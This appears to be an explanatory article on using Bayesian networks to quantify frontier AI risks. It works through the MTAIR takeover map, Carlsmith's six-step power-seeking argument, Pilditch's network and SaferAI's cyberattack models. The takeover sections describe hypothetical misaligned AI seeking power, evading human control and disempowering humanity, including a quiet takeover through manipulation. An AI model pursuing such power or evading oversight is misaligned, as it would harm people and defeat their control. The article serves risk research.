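# Bayesian networks for quantitative risk modelling of frontier AI harms

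## How a Bayesian network turns judgements into a risk estimate

Quantitative risk modelling estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be by writing down the steps that lead to it and putting a number on each. Engineers have applied it to nuclear reactors since the 1970s. More recently, several research groups have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, often using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes' states. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used a diagram of this family to map routes to an AI takeover. The research organisation SaferAI built nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed Bayesian networks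 as a basis for deciding when a risk has become intolerable.

These groups complain that AI developers mostly measure capability. For example, a developer might give an AI model a set of hacking puzzles and record the share it solves. That score doesn't show who would use the model for an attack, how often, against which targets, how well those targets defend themselves or how much damage a successful attack would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model and not as its output, since they measure neither likelihood nor harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley proposal, adds that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards in place and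 the attackers who are active. Estimating risk from a test score thus requires combining it with all these other quantities, most of which nobody has measured.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

The variables in a Bayesian network are its nodes. Each node has a set of states, often just "yes" and "no", exactly one of which is true, so their probabilities add up to one. An arrow from one node to another marks the first as a direct cause, or "parent", of the second. A node without parents needs only a starting probability for each state, called its prior. A node with parents needs a conditional probability table, which has one row for each combination of the parents' states.

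The probabilities are degrees of belief. Analysts can base them on incident records or experiments. Where those are missing, they can use an expert's estimate and revise it when evidence arrives. A network can therefore estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but it also calculates the same way whether its inputs are guesses or data.

What holds the diagram and the tables together is one equation. For variables x₁ to xₙ, the probability that they all take particular values at once is

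P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

or, in words, the product of one table entry per node. Part of this is true of any set of variables. The rules of probability always allow an analyst to put the variables in some order and multiply the chance of the first, the chance of the second given the first, the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. The network adds an assumption. If causes come before effects in the ordering, then each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parents, and the analyst can drop the rest. Every missing arrow is thus a claim about the world, namely that one thing has no direct influence on another, and a critic can dispute it just as well as any of the numbers.

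The assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities an analyst has to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and without any structure the analyst would need a probability for almost every one. If no variable has more than three parents, the analyst has to fill in at most 160 table rows.

### From four judgements to one risk

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that an AI model capable of helping with some kind of attack exists (C), and a 0.25 probability that the likely targets have weak defences (W). There is no arrow between C and W, so they are independent. Both have an arrow to a third node, harm within the year, whose table has four rows. The table below shows these rows alongside the probability of each combination of C and W.

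| Capable model (C) | Weak defences (W) | Chance of this combination | Chance of harm, given the combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| yes | no | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.0120 |
| no | yes | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| no | no | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |

The last column adds up to 0.044, so the probability of harm is 4.4%. If the harm would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $2.2 million a year.

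The same table also works backwards. Suppose that harm does occur, and nobody yet knows whether a capable model was available. The two rows with a capable model contribute 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.032 of the total 0.044, so

P(C | harm) = 0.032 / 0.044 ≈ 0.73

Observing the harm raises the probability that the model is capable from 0.40 to 0.73. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley call this diagnostic reasoning and consider it one of the method's main attractions, because an analyst can start from a crossed threshold and infer its most probable causes.

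Analysts can also fix one node and run the network forwards to see how the risk depends on it. The chance of harm is 8% if the capable model certainly exists and 2% if it certainly does not. Changing the table entries, which is called sensitivity analysis, shows which judgements matter most. The situation in the first row comes up only one time in ten but accounts for 45% of the total risk. Raising that row's entry from 0.20 to 0.40 would increase the total from 4.4% to 6.4%, while doubling the entry in the last row would increase it only to about 4.9%. These comparisons give analysts some idea of where better evidence would be worth gathering.

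Capable AI models may also help defenders find and repair their own weaknesses. If so, the diagram needs an arrow from C to W, and the single figure of 0.25 must be replaced by two, one for a world with the capable model and one for a world without it. This would change the risk estimate even if the estimates of harm stayed the same.

### Why shared causes matter

Skipping the diagram and simply multiplying the estimated chances of each step in an attack can give the wrong answer. In a second invented example, an attack has two stages, and both must succeed. The attacker relies on an AI model that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if the model is strong and 0.1 if it is weak.

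Averaged over the two possibilities, each stage succeeds half the time, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the stages share a cause. Half the time the model is strong and both stages succeed with probability 0.81; half the time it is weak and both succeed with probability 0.01. The true joint probability is

0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41

The error from assuming independence grows with the length of the chain. For five such stages, multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.03, but the true figure is about 0.30, nearly ten times as high. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If the attacker needed only one of the two stages to work, it would give 0.75 instead of the correct 0.59.

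A Bayesian network can represent dependence between the stages of an attack by including the AI model's strength as a node with an arrow to each stage. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' capabilities are probably correlated across the steps of an attack. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is likely to be useful for evading detection too. Most current risk models nevertheless assume that their parameters are independent.

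Including the shared cause in the network also lets an analyst distinguish between observing an event and bringing it about. An analyst who sees the first stage succeed has evidence that the model is strong, and should raise the probability of the second stage from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.41 divided by 0.5). If a tester instead gives the attacker the result of the first stage, that is no evidence of a strong model, and the probability of the second stage stays at 0.5. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, later worked out general rules for predicting the effects of such interventions. They matter here because a regulator considering a safeguard wants to know what would happen if it were imposed, which past correlations between safeguards and attacks may not show. The rules only help if the network's arrows run from causes to effects.

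### What the method costs

The first drawback is the size of the tables. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and if each parent has three states it needs 59,049. No expert will supply a thousand considered probabilities for a single node. Modellers can shrink the tables by grouping causes. Ten yes-or-no parents might feed two yes-or-no intermediate nodes, five to each, such as "attacker's overall skill" and "target's overall exposure", which then feed the final node. This needs only 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 rows, but it adds the assumption that the ten causes affect the outcome only through the two intermediate nodes.

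Leaving out dependencies between parameters is dangerous, but each correlation a modeller includes is another quantity to estimate. Five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have forty-five. The workshop paper acknowledges that the uncertainty from these extra quantities sometimes defeats the purpose of including them, and it therefore argues for small models. Several workshop participants doubted that the data now available could justify detailed models at all.

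The second limitation is that, because loops are banned, a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A run of successful attacks leads companies to spend more on security, better security pushes attackers towards other methods, and the new methods change how often attacks succeed. Drawn as arrows, these effects form a loop, so the variables cannot be put in the order the equation relies on, with each one after its causes.

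A Bayesian network can represent feedback between attackers and defenders indirectly, if the modeller makes a separate copy of each node for each period. This month's attacks then influence next month's defences, which influence the attacks of the month after, so every arrow runs forward in time. But tracking five variables monthly for a year takes sixty nodes, and somebody has to judge how quickly each side responds. The workshop paper's alternatives are to keep the network static and rebuild it often, or to simulate attackers and defenders as individual agents. Participants worried that a field so short of resources would struggle to keep its models up to date. A static network is probably adequate for comparing two safeguards this year, but it looks much weaker for a forecast over several years, where the outcome depends mostly on how the two sides adapt.

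### Older methods and the nuclear precedent

Bayesian networks are similar to several other methods. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches forwards to the possible outcomes, depending on whether each safeguard works or fails. An influence diagram shows variables and the influences between them, often with decisions and outcomes, and may include probabilities. These methods overlap heavily with Bayesian networks. For example, an AND gate is equivalent to a conditional probability table that contains only zeros and ones.

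The workshop's write-up cites nuclear risk assessment, which used fault trees and event trees, as a particular inspiration. In the 1970s a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, set out to calculate the chance and consequences of a serious reactor accident, though there was hardly any record of such accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The NRC's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

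Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the NRC commissioned an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the general method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed that the team had greatly understated the margins of error. Their reasons included sparse data and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. The two attack stages raise the same problem. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the Commission was withdrawing its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. The Commission still let its staff use the method to rank accident sequences or compare designs, provided that the data were good enough.

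The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock credits the accident with rescuing the report. Even so, it took until 1995 for the NRC to adopt, in *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, an overall policy of using such methods more widely, as far as the data and techniques allowed. The NRC meant them to complement its older deterministic rules, which require a plant to withstand a fixed set of accidents, however improbable.

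AI risk modellers can reasonably conclude from this that a method may be useful well before its headline number deserves any trust. The parallel may not extend much further. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, and they had operating records and test results for many of its components. According to the workshop, most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail in an open-ended environment cannot be listed. There is also no AI equivalent of a valve's failure rate, so many of the entries in an AI risk network have to come from people's judgement.

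## The MTAIR project and its model of AI takeover

The MTAIR project began by mapping the judgements on which people disagree, before quantifying them. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), a series of posts written with several colleagues, expanded it into a much larger map of hypotheses about AI catastrophe. The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building influence diagrams, which lets readers open a box to see another diagram inside.

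Some of these boxes, or modules, cover the inputs to AI progress: computer hardware, neuroscience, the technical requirements for advanced AI, and what analogies such as human evolution suggest about intelligence. These feed into a module on the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, which is AI at or above roughly human level. Further modules cover how suddenly capabilities might jump after that, whether training might produce systems with goals of their own, and how much various kinds of safety research would help. The model ends with two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned AI system, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, alone or in a coalition. In the other, humans lose control gradually rather than through a single takeover.

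One path through the map starts with the falling cost of computing, which affects when high-level machine intelligence arrives. Whether such a system would act as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. If it tried and this was feasible, its capabilities could grow very fast, making a decisive advantage more likely. This kind of catastrophe also requires misalignment. People might prevent it by aligning the system in advance, or by keeping the system correctable and fixing problems as they appear. Researchers dispute most of these links, and the team wanted to show which disputes affect which others.

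The map has no loops, so it has the form of a Bayesian network, but its arrows show which hypotheses are evidence for which others and need not run from cause to effect. For example, the analogy with human evolution can change someone's estimate of how fast AI will improve without influencing AI itself. The map is therefore less suited to predicting the effects of a new policy, although the team also hoped to use it to compare strategies.

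In the planned second stage, experts would supply probabilities, and a Monte Carlo simulation would draw many random values for each uncertain input to estimate the chance of each catastrophe. This stage was still mostly a plan in 2021. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that "can incorporate" probability estimates. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated case study by the program's maker, reports that an attempt to quantify selected parts of the map was under way. No version of the whole map with probabilities filled in seems to have followed. In 2023 the team published a much smaller numerical model, built around one existing argument.

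### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He estimates the chance that by 2070 they cause an existential catastrophe, loosely defined as a drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth. To do this, he breaks the path to catastrophe into six propositions and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

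| Proposition (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
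| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication assumes that a catastrophe needs all six steps, but not that the steps are independent, because each estimate already takes the earlier steps as given. Carlsmith says that the first assumption is not strictly true, since less capable systems might also seek power, for example, and therefore regards the product as a lower bound. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to add a percentage point or two for such cases. Low and high values for the inputs gave results ranging from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new values for the six steps.

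### A distribution over each probability

Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and make their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents the MTAIR team's model, which includes these estimates and lets users select particular reviewers or enter their own numbers. With each reviewer's answers entered as single numbers, the median chance of catastrophe is 9.15%. The reviewers' estimates differed widely, and a few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps.

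The modellers doubted that one number averaged from such different opinions would be credible. They replaced each of the six estimates with a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over what the probability should be, and called the doubt it represents "meta-uncertainty". The distribution they chose is the logit-normal. The logit of a probability p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. A logit can be any number, so the modellers could let it follow an ordinary bell curve and convert the results back into probabilities, which then always lie between 0 and 1. They centred each curve on the chosen estimate and matched its variance to that of the reviewers' logits. The resulting distribution was almost flat for whether APS systems will be feasible in time, and bunched near 1 for whether disempowerment would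 be a catastrophe. Each run of the simulation draws one value for each of the six propositions and multiplies them.

About 10% of the products exceed 17% and about 5% exceed 27% when the simulation takes the median of all reviewers as its centre and uses their spread. A later plot in the same post uses the spread of a selection of reviewers that the modellers do not name. In that plot, half of the products are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%. The modellers read these curves as the share of experts who hold each view. That is too literal, because the simulation draws the six values independently. It can combine one reviewer's optimism about timelines with another's pessimism about alignment, producing a view that perhaps no reviewer holds.

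The modellers also wanted to allow for doubts about the argument as a whole. They added five "outside-view" considerations, which compare it with broader classes of claims:

- how new species have displaced older ones
- how reliable past arguments about human extinction have been
- how likely it is that this century is the most important in history
- how accurate long-range forecasts usually are
- how often predictions about transformative technologies come true

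Users rate how strongly such considerations support a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and decide how much weight to give them relative to the six-step model. If the six steps give 5% and the outside view gives 1%, a simple weighted average is 4% when the six steps are weighted three to one, and 3% when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give the outside view more influence than the modellers' default did. The choice of weights is also a judgement, because there is no track record of similar forecasts from which to calculate them.

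### Why the median falls and the mean does not

A writer using the pseudonym Froolow earlier added second-order uncertainty to Carlsmith's six inputs and found that the estimated risk went down. The MTAIR model reproduces this result. With Carlsmith's estimates as single numbers, the estimated risk is 5%. As the modellers widen all six distributions around those estimates, the median falls to about 0.75% at the widest setting they plot, but the mean barely moves. The lower median therefore doesn't imply that people are safer the less they know about AI.

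An invented example with two factors shows why. Suppose that both must happen for a catastrophe, and that each has a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.25. Now suppose that nobody is sure of these probabilities, and that each is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, independently of the other. The average of each factor is still 0.5, but there are now nine equally likely products:

0.01, 0.05, 0.05, 0.09, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45, 0.45, 0.81

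The nine products still have a mean of 0.25, but their median is only 0.09. A product is large only when both factors are high, so most of the products are small and a few large ones raise the mean. The effect is stronger with six factors.

The mean is the right answer to Carlsmith's question. If nine equally likely states of the world carry these nine risks, the overall chance of catastrophe is their average, 25%, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that figure. The median only describes the middle of the range of opinion. The MTAIR modellers make the same point, and suggest that the spread can still indicate how far new information might move someone's estimate.

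They contrast this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Estimates of the number of civilisations also multiply many uncertain factors. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed that widening the distributions for these factors makes an empty galaxy much more likely. The effect is real in this case because the question is how likely the number of civilisations is to be below one, and wider distributions increase that probability.

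The mean stays constant only under certain conditions. For two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The MTAIR model sets it to zero for all six inputs, though its builders admit that this is probably wrong. If the two factors in the example always took the same value, the three possible products would be 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and the mean would rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Something similar could easily be true of Carlsmith's inputs. Someone who has underestimated the difficulty of alignment, for example, has probably also underestimated the chance that deployed systems will do serious damage. The mean in the MTAIR model may therefore be too low. (It also drifts down very slightly for a technical reason: the modellers held each input's median fixed, and not its mean.)

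### Does a chain of steps understate the risk?

Critics also object to the chain itself, and Carlsmith acknowledges several ways it could mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so underestimate the later ones. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, however good it is. And a catastrophe may skip a step. Participants at the MTAIR workshop found that the step requiring $1 trillion of damage fitted poorly with some takeovers they could imagine, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

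In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that dividing up the risk this way has pushed Carlsmith, the other reviewers and readers towards estimates that are too low. Lifland would instead start from what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, makes the related objection that disaster is the default and survival needs many things to go right. For example, someone has to build an aligned system and then use it quickly enough to stop everyone else's dangerous ones. On this view, each added step lowers the chance of survival rather than the chance of disaster.

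Carlsmith defends using six steps on the grounds that shortening an argument can hide the steps it depends on. A three-step version, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. Carlsmith concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

The MTAIR modellers reply to Soares partly with mathematics. If survival requires several things to go right, widening the distributions lowers the median chance of survival, so uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. Suppose the two factors in the example above are conditions for survival. Without second-order uncertainty, the risk is 75%. With it, the median risk is 91%, but the mean is still 75%. In both framings, therefore, the risk only appears to change.

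The modellers suspect that requiring a clear path to safety overstates the risk, because people have often survived earlier dangers without one. But they take seriously Soares's argument that AI is different because many groups are working on it and any one of them might cause the catastrophe. They conclude that the right framing is uncertain, and suggest comparing Carlsmith's model with one in which survival needs several successes. They also propose a shorter version of Carlsmith's chain. In 2023 they had built only the Carlsmith model. The comparison would be worth making, because people may well give different numbers under the two framings, and using the mean does not correct for that.

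### Two successors

Pilditch, in *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, replaced the single chain with a Bayesian network of eleven yes-or-no variables. Pilditch, a specialist in reasoning under uncertainty rather than AI, wrote it for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The structure comes partly from criminal trials. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system needs the means (enough power), a motive (misaligned goals) and an opportunity (a way around human control). Somebody must also have built it, and the incentive to do so depends on whether its users can recognise the danger. The existence of a workable design is a direct cause of four other variables, so the network represents some of the dependence that a simple chain leaves out.

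Pilditch gave the uncertain table entries margins of error and ran the network 10,000 times for each future year. The resulting chance of catastrophe was 1.7% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.5% by 2100, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If someone has built artificial general intelligence, the figure for 2070 rises to 5.3%.

Some of the inputs came from Carlsmith and other forecasters, and Pilditch supplied the rest as placeholders. Pilditch reports no test of the results against outside experts or data, and left a systematic sensitivity analysis for later. The central table entries allow a rough one. Pilditch assumes that a dangerous system has an 80% chance of attracting enough incentive if its users cannot recognise the danger, but only a 1% chance if they can. These entries imply a risk by 2070 of about 2.9% in the first case and 0.2% in the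 second. The headline figure of 1.7% depends heavily on Pilditch's guess that the two cases are equally likely.

Building a network like this by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025) tried to automate the work with language models in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. In the resulting system, AMTAIR, a language model first reads a text and lists its main claims and which claims influence which. The software then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model bases its answers on figures or words like "likely" in the text. Ordinary code turns the answers into a network and draws it.

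Meyer applied AMTAIR to Carlsmith's report and obtained a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows. The thesis's technical chapter, *AMTAIR: Design and Implementation*, includes an excerpt of this network in which the probabilities are inconsistent. Disempowerment has a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe has a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens, so catastrophe should be about 20% likely, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% matches the product of only the first three probabilities in Carlsmith's argument, while the product up to disempowerment is 5.4%. The chapter's simpler test case, a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar error, with the overall probabilities of the sprinkler and the wet grass apparently swapped.

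Meyer also asked two people to independently turn a different paper on AI risk into a network by hand. They agreed almost completely on the main variables and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. Meyer compared AMTAIR's networks with the human ones only informally, and left thorough validation to future work. The system used GPT-4 and Claude, and newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the disagreement over probabilities comes from the wording of the texts. Meyer notes that reasonable readers might assign anything from 40% to 70% to the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare".

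## Two network models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than an AI takeover, because they happen all the time and leave at least a patchy record of losses. SaferAI published nine models of them in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly loss from nine kinds of attack, first for attackers who get no significant help from AI (the baseline risk) and then for attackers who do. The difference is the uplift. Each model multiplies four risk factors:

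expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They also want to apply it to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They hope it will let people say, for example, with 90% confidence that an AI model with a certain benchmark score will push expected annual damage above $1 billion.

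### Choosing the scenarios

The modellers describe each attack by its actor, target and type. They rank actors on a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from amateurs (level 1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the attack types come from records of real incidents and discussions with security experts. This gives far too many combinations, so they kept only those that were common in the past, realistic, different from one another and likely to get worse with AI. For example, they dropped attacks by amateurs on critical infrastructure.

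| Actor level | Target | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| 2 | Small data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing login details for resale |
| 3 | Banks, retailers, internet companies | Denial of service |
| 3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
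| 4 | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| 4 | Major power company | Sabotage |
| 5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The modellers compare the scenarios in each pair to see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets.

### From a benchmark score to a loss

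In the small-business ransomware model, the attacker is a group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million. They get their ransomware from a larger organisation, steal and encrypt a firm's data, and demand payment.

The network starts with two risk indicators. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, which the modellers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can detect, exploit or patch vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems whose owners pay outsiders to report flaws. Each benchmark is a node, and its state is the hardest task that the attackers' AI can solve. Every uncertain risk factor depends on one of these two nodes.

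Experts estimate each factor on the assumption that the AI can solve a given task and every easier one. Real systems do not always follow this pattern. In the best BountyBench result available to the modellers, the system detected five vulnerabilities, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers then added ranks from the easiest task upwards, stopping before the total exceeded 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve exactly the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

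The baseline figures come from incident reports and a good deal of judgement. To estimate the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 customers of ransomware suppliers. They assume that 200 are groups of the right kind, 40% of these target firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that last group get in by exploiting a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups (plausible range 1 to 40). Each group makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

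For the chance of success, the modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They include a tactic as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. The overall chance is then

P(success) = ∏ᵢ P(stage i succeeds | stage i − 1 succeeded, benchmark score)

Five stages have baseline probabilities low enough to matter much: initial access (60%), execution (50%), privilege escalation (70%), lateral movement (65%) and impact (80%). Their product is

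0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

The other stages rarely fail, and the modellers' own working figure for the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 10%. At that rate, ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 200 times. About 30% of victims pay, which makes about 60 ransoms a year. The damage factor covers the ransom and the victim's recovery costs. The attackers hope for an average ransom of about $100,000. To estimate the loss with AI, the modellers set the two benchmark nodes to the AI's level and replace the baseline values with the experts' estimates for that level.

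### When the previous stage is enough

Strictly, the probability of each stage should be conditional on all earlier stages, but SaferAI's formula conditions only on the previous one. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that every stage is necessary for the attack to succeed. That isn't sufficient, because the first stage can be necessary and still provide information about the third that the second doesn't.

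The shortcut is valid if success at a stage implies success at all earlier stages, because "the previous stage succeeded" and "all previous stages succeeded" then describe the same event. For example, nobody can spread through a network without first getting into it. The shortcut is also valid if the earlier stages add no information once the previous one is known, which statisticians call the Markov property. Neither condition is guaranteed here. The modellers note that real attacks may use the tactics in a different order, or use the same one several times.

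The error can be moderate. In the earlier invented example of five stages that all depend on one strong or weak AI model, conditioning only on the previous stage gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.23. This understates the correct risk of 0.30 by about a quarter, while assuming independence gives only 0.03. Conditioning on the benchmark score as well reduces the error further, because the score partly reflects the AI's strength. But it doesn't account for differences between victims, and a firm with a good security team is harder to beat at every stage, whatever AI the attackers have.

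The simplest remedy is to define each probability as the chance that a stage succeeds given that all earlier stages succeeded, which makes the product correct without any Markov assumption. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reuse SaferAI's approach with this definition in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. However, they take their stage values for ransomware from SaferAI's model, so the new definition hasn't yet improved the estimates. Experts told that "the previous stage succeeded" may well picture an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages, in which case SaferAI's product is also correct.

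Because the formula includes only the probabilities needed for a complete attack, the network also can't calculate how likely one stage is given the result of another. It calculates forwards from benchmark to loss, and analysts can't use it to infer the probable causes of an observed attack.

### From estimates to distributions

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The software treats the best guess as the peak of a curve, or mode, and fits the rest of the curve to the range. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If the mode is m, the mean is

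(a + 4m + b) / 6

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give a misleading total, because a best guess is a mode, and the mode of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The most likely number of ransomware groups is 10, but if 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. Because 1 and 40 are only the 5th and 95th percentiles, the fitted curve extends further and its mean is higher still. Distributions for probabilities near 1 skew the other way, so their means are lower than their modes. For example, a beta distribution with a mode of 0.9 can have a mean of 0.83. Five independent stages like this have a mean joint probability of 0.40, whereas multiplying the modes gives 0.59.

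The Monte Carlo simulation repeats the same steps many times: it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, draws every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies them. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 30 groups with a 30% chance. If each group tries once, the experts predict 1 and 9 successful attacks, or 5 on average. Picking an expert separately for each factor would lower the average to 4 and include combinations that neither expert believes. SaferAI's method avoids this problem, but the MTAIR model does not.

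### Which factor causes the increase?

The modellers also want to know how much of the uplift comes from each factor. In an invented example, AI raises the number of attackers by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 1.6 and damage by 1.1. The loss rises by

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 2.53

If the baseline loss is $100 million, the new loss is $253 million. How much of the extra $153 million is attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. The higher chance of success adds $60 million if it changes first and $95 million if it changes last, after the other factors have increased the total.

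SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. It applies them to the logarithm of the loss. This makes the order irrelevant, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

| Factor | Increase | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.2 | 0.182 | 20% |
| Attempts | 1.2 | 0.182 | 20% |
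| Chance of success | 1.6 | 0.470 | 51% |
| Damage | 1.1 | 0.095 | 10% |

The chance of success accounts for about half of the increase. A factor that falls gets a negative share, and SaferAI scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. The shares therefore don't show how large the uplift is. If one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are 50% and −50%, although the loss hasn't changed.

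### Results for the AI of October 2025

With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, though this is probably due more to the estimates than to AI. Losses were higher still at benchmark saturation, the level at which AI can reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. The modellers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the count of seven doesn't show how much of cybercrime in general is getting worse.

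No single factor dominated. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because more attempts also mean more chances of getting caught. Phishing had the largest uplift at the October 2025 level, but this estimate deserves particular caution because neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people. AI helped most with the execution, impact and initial access stages of an attack, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

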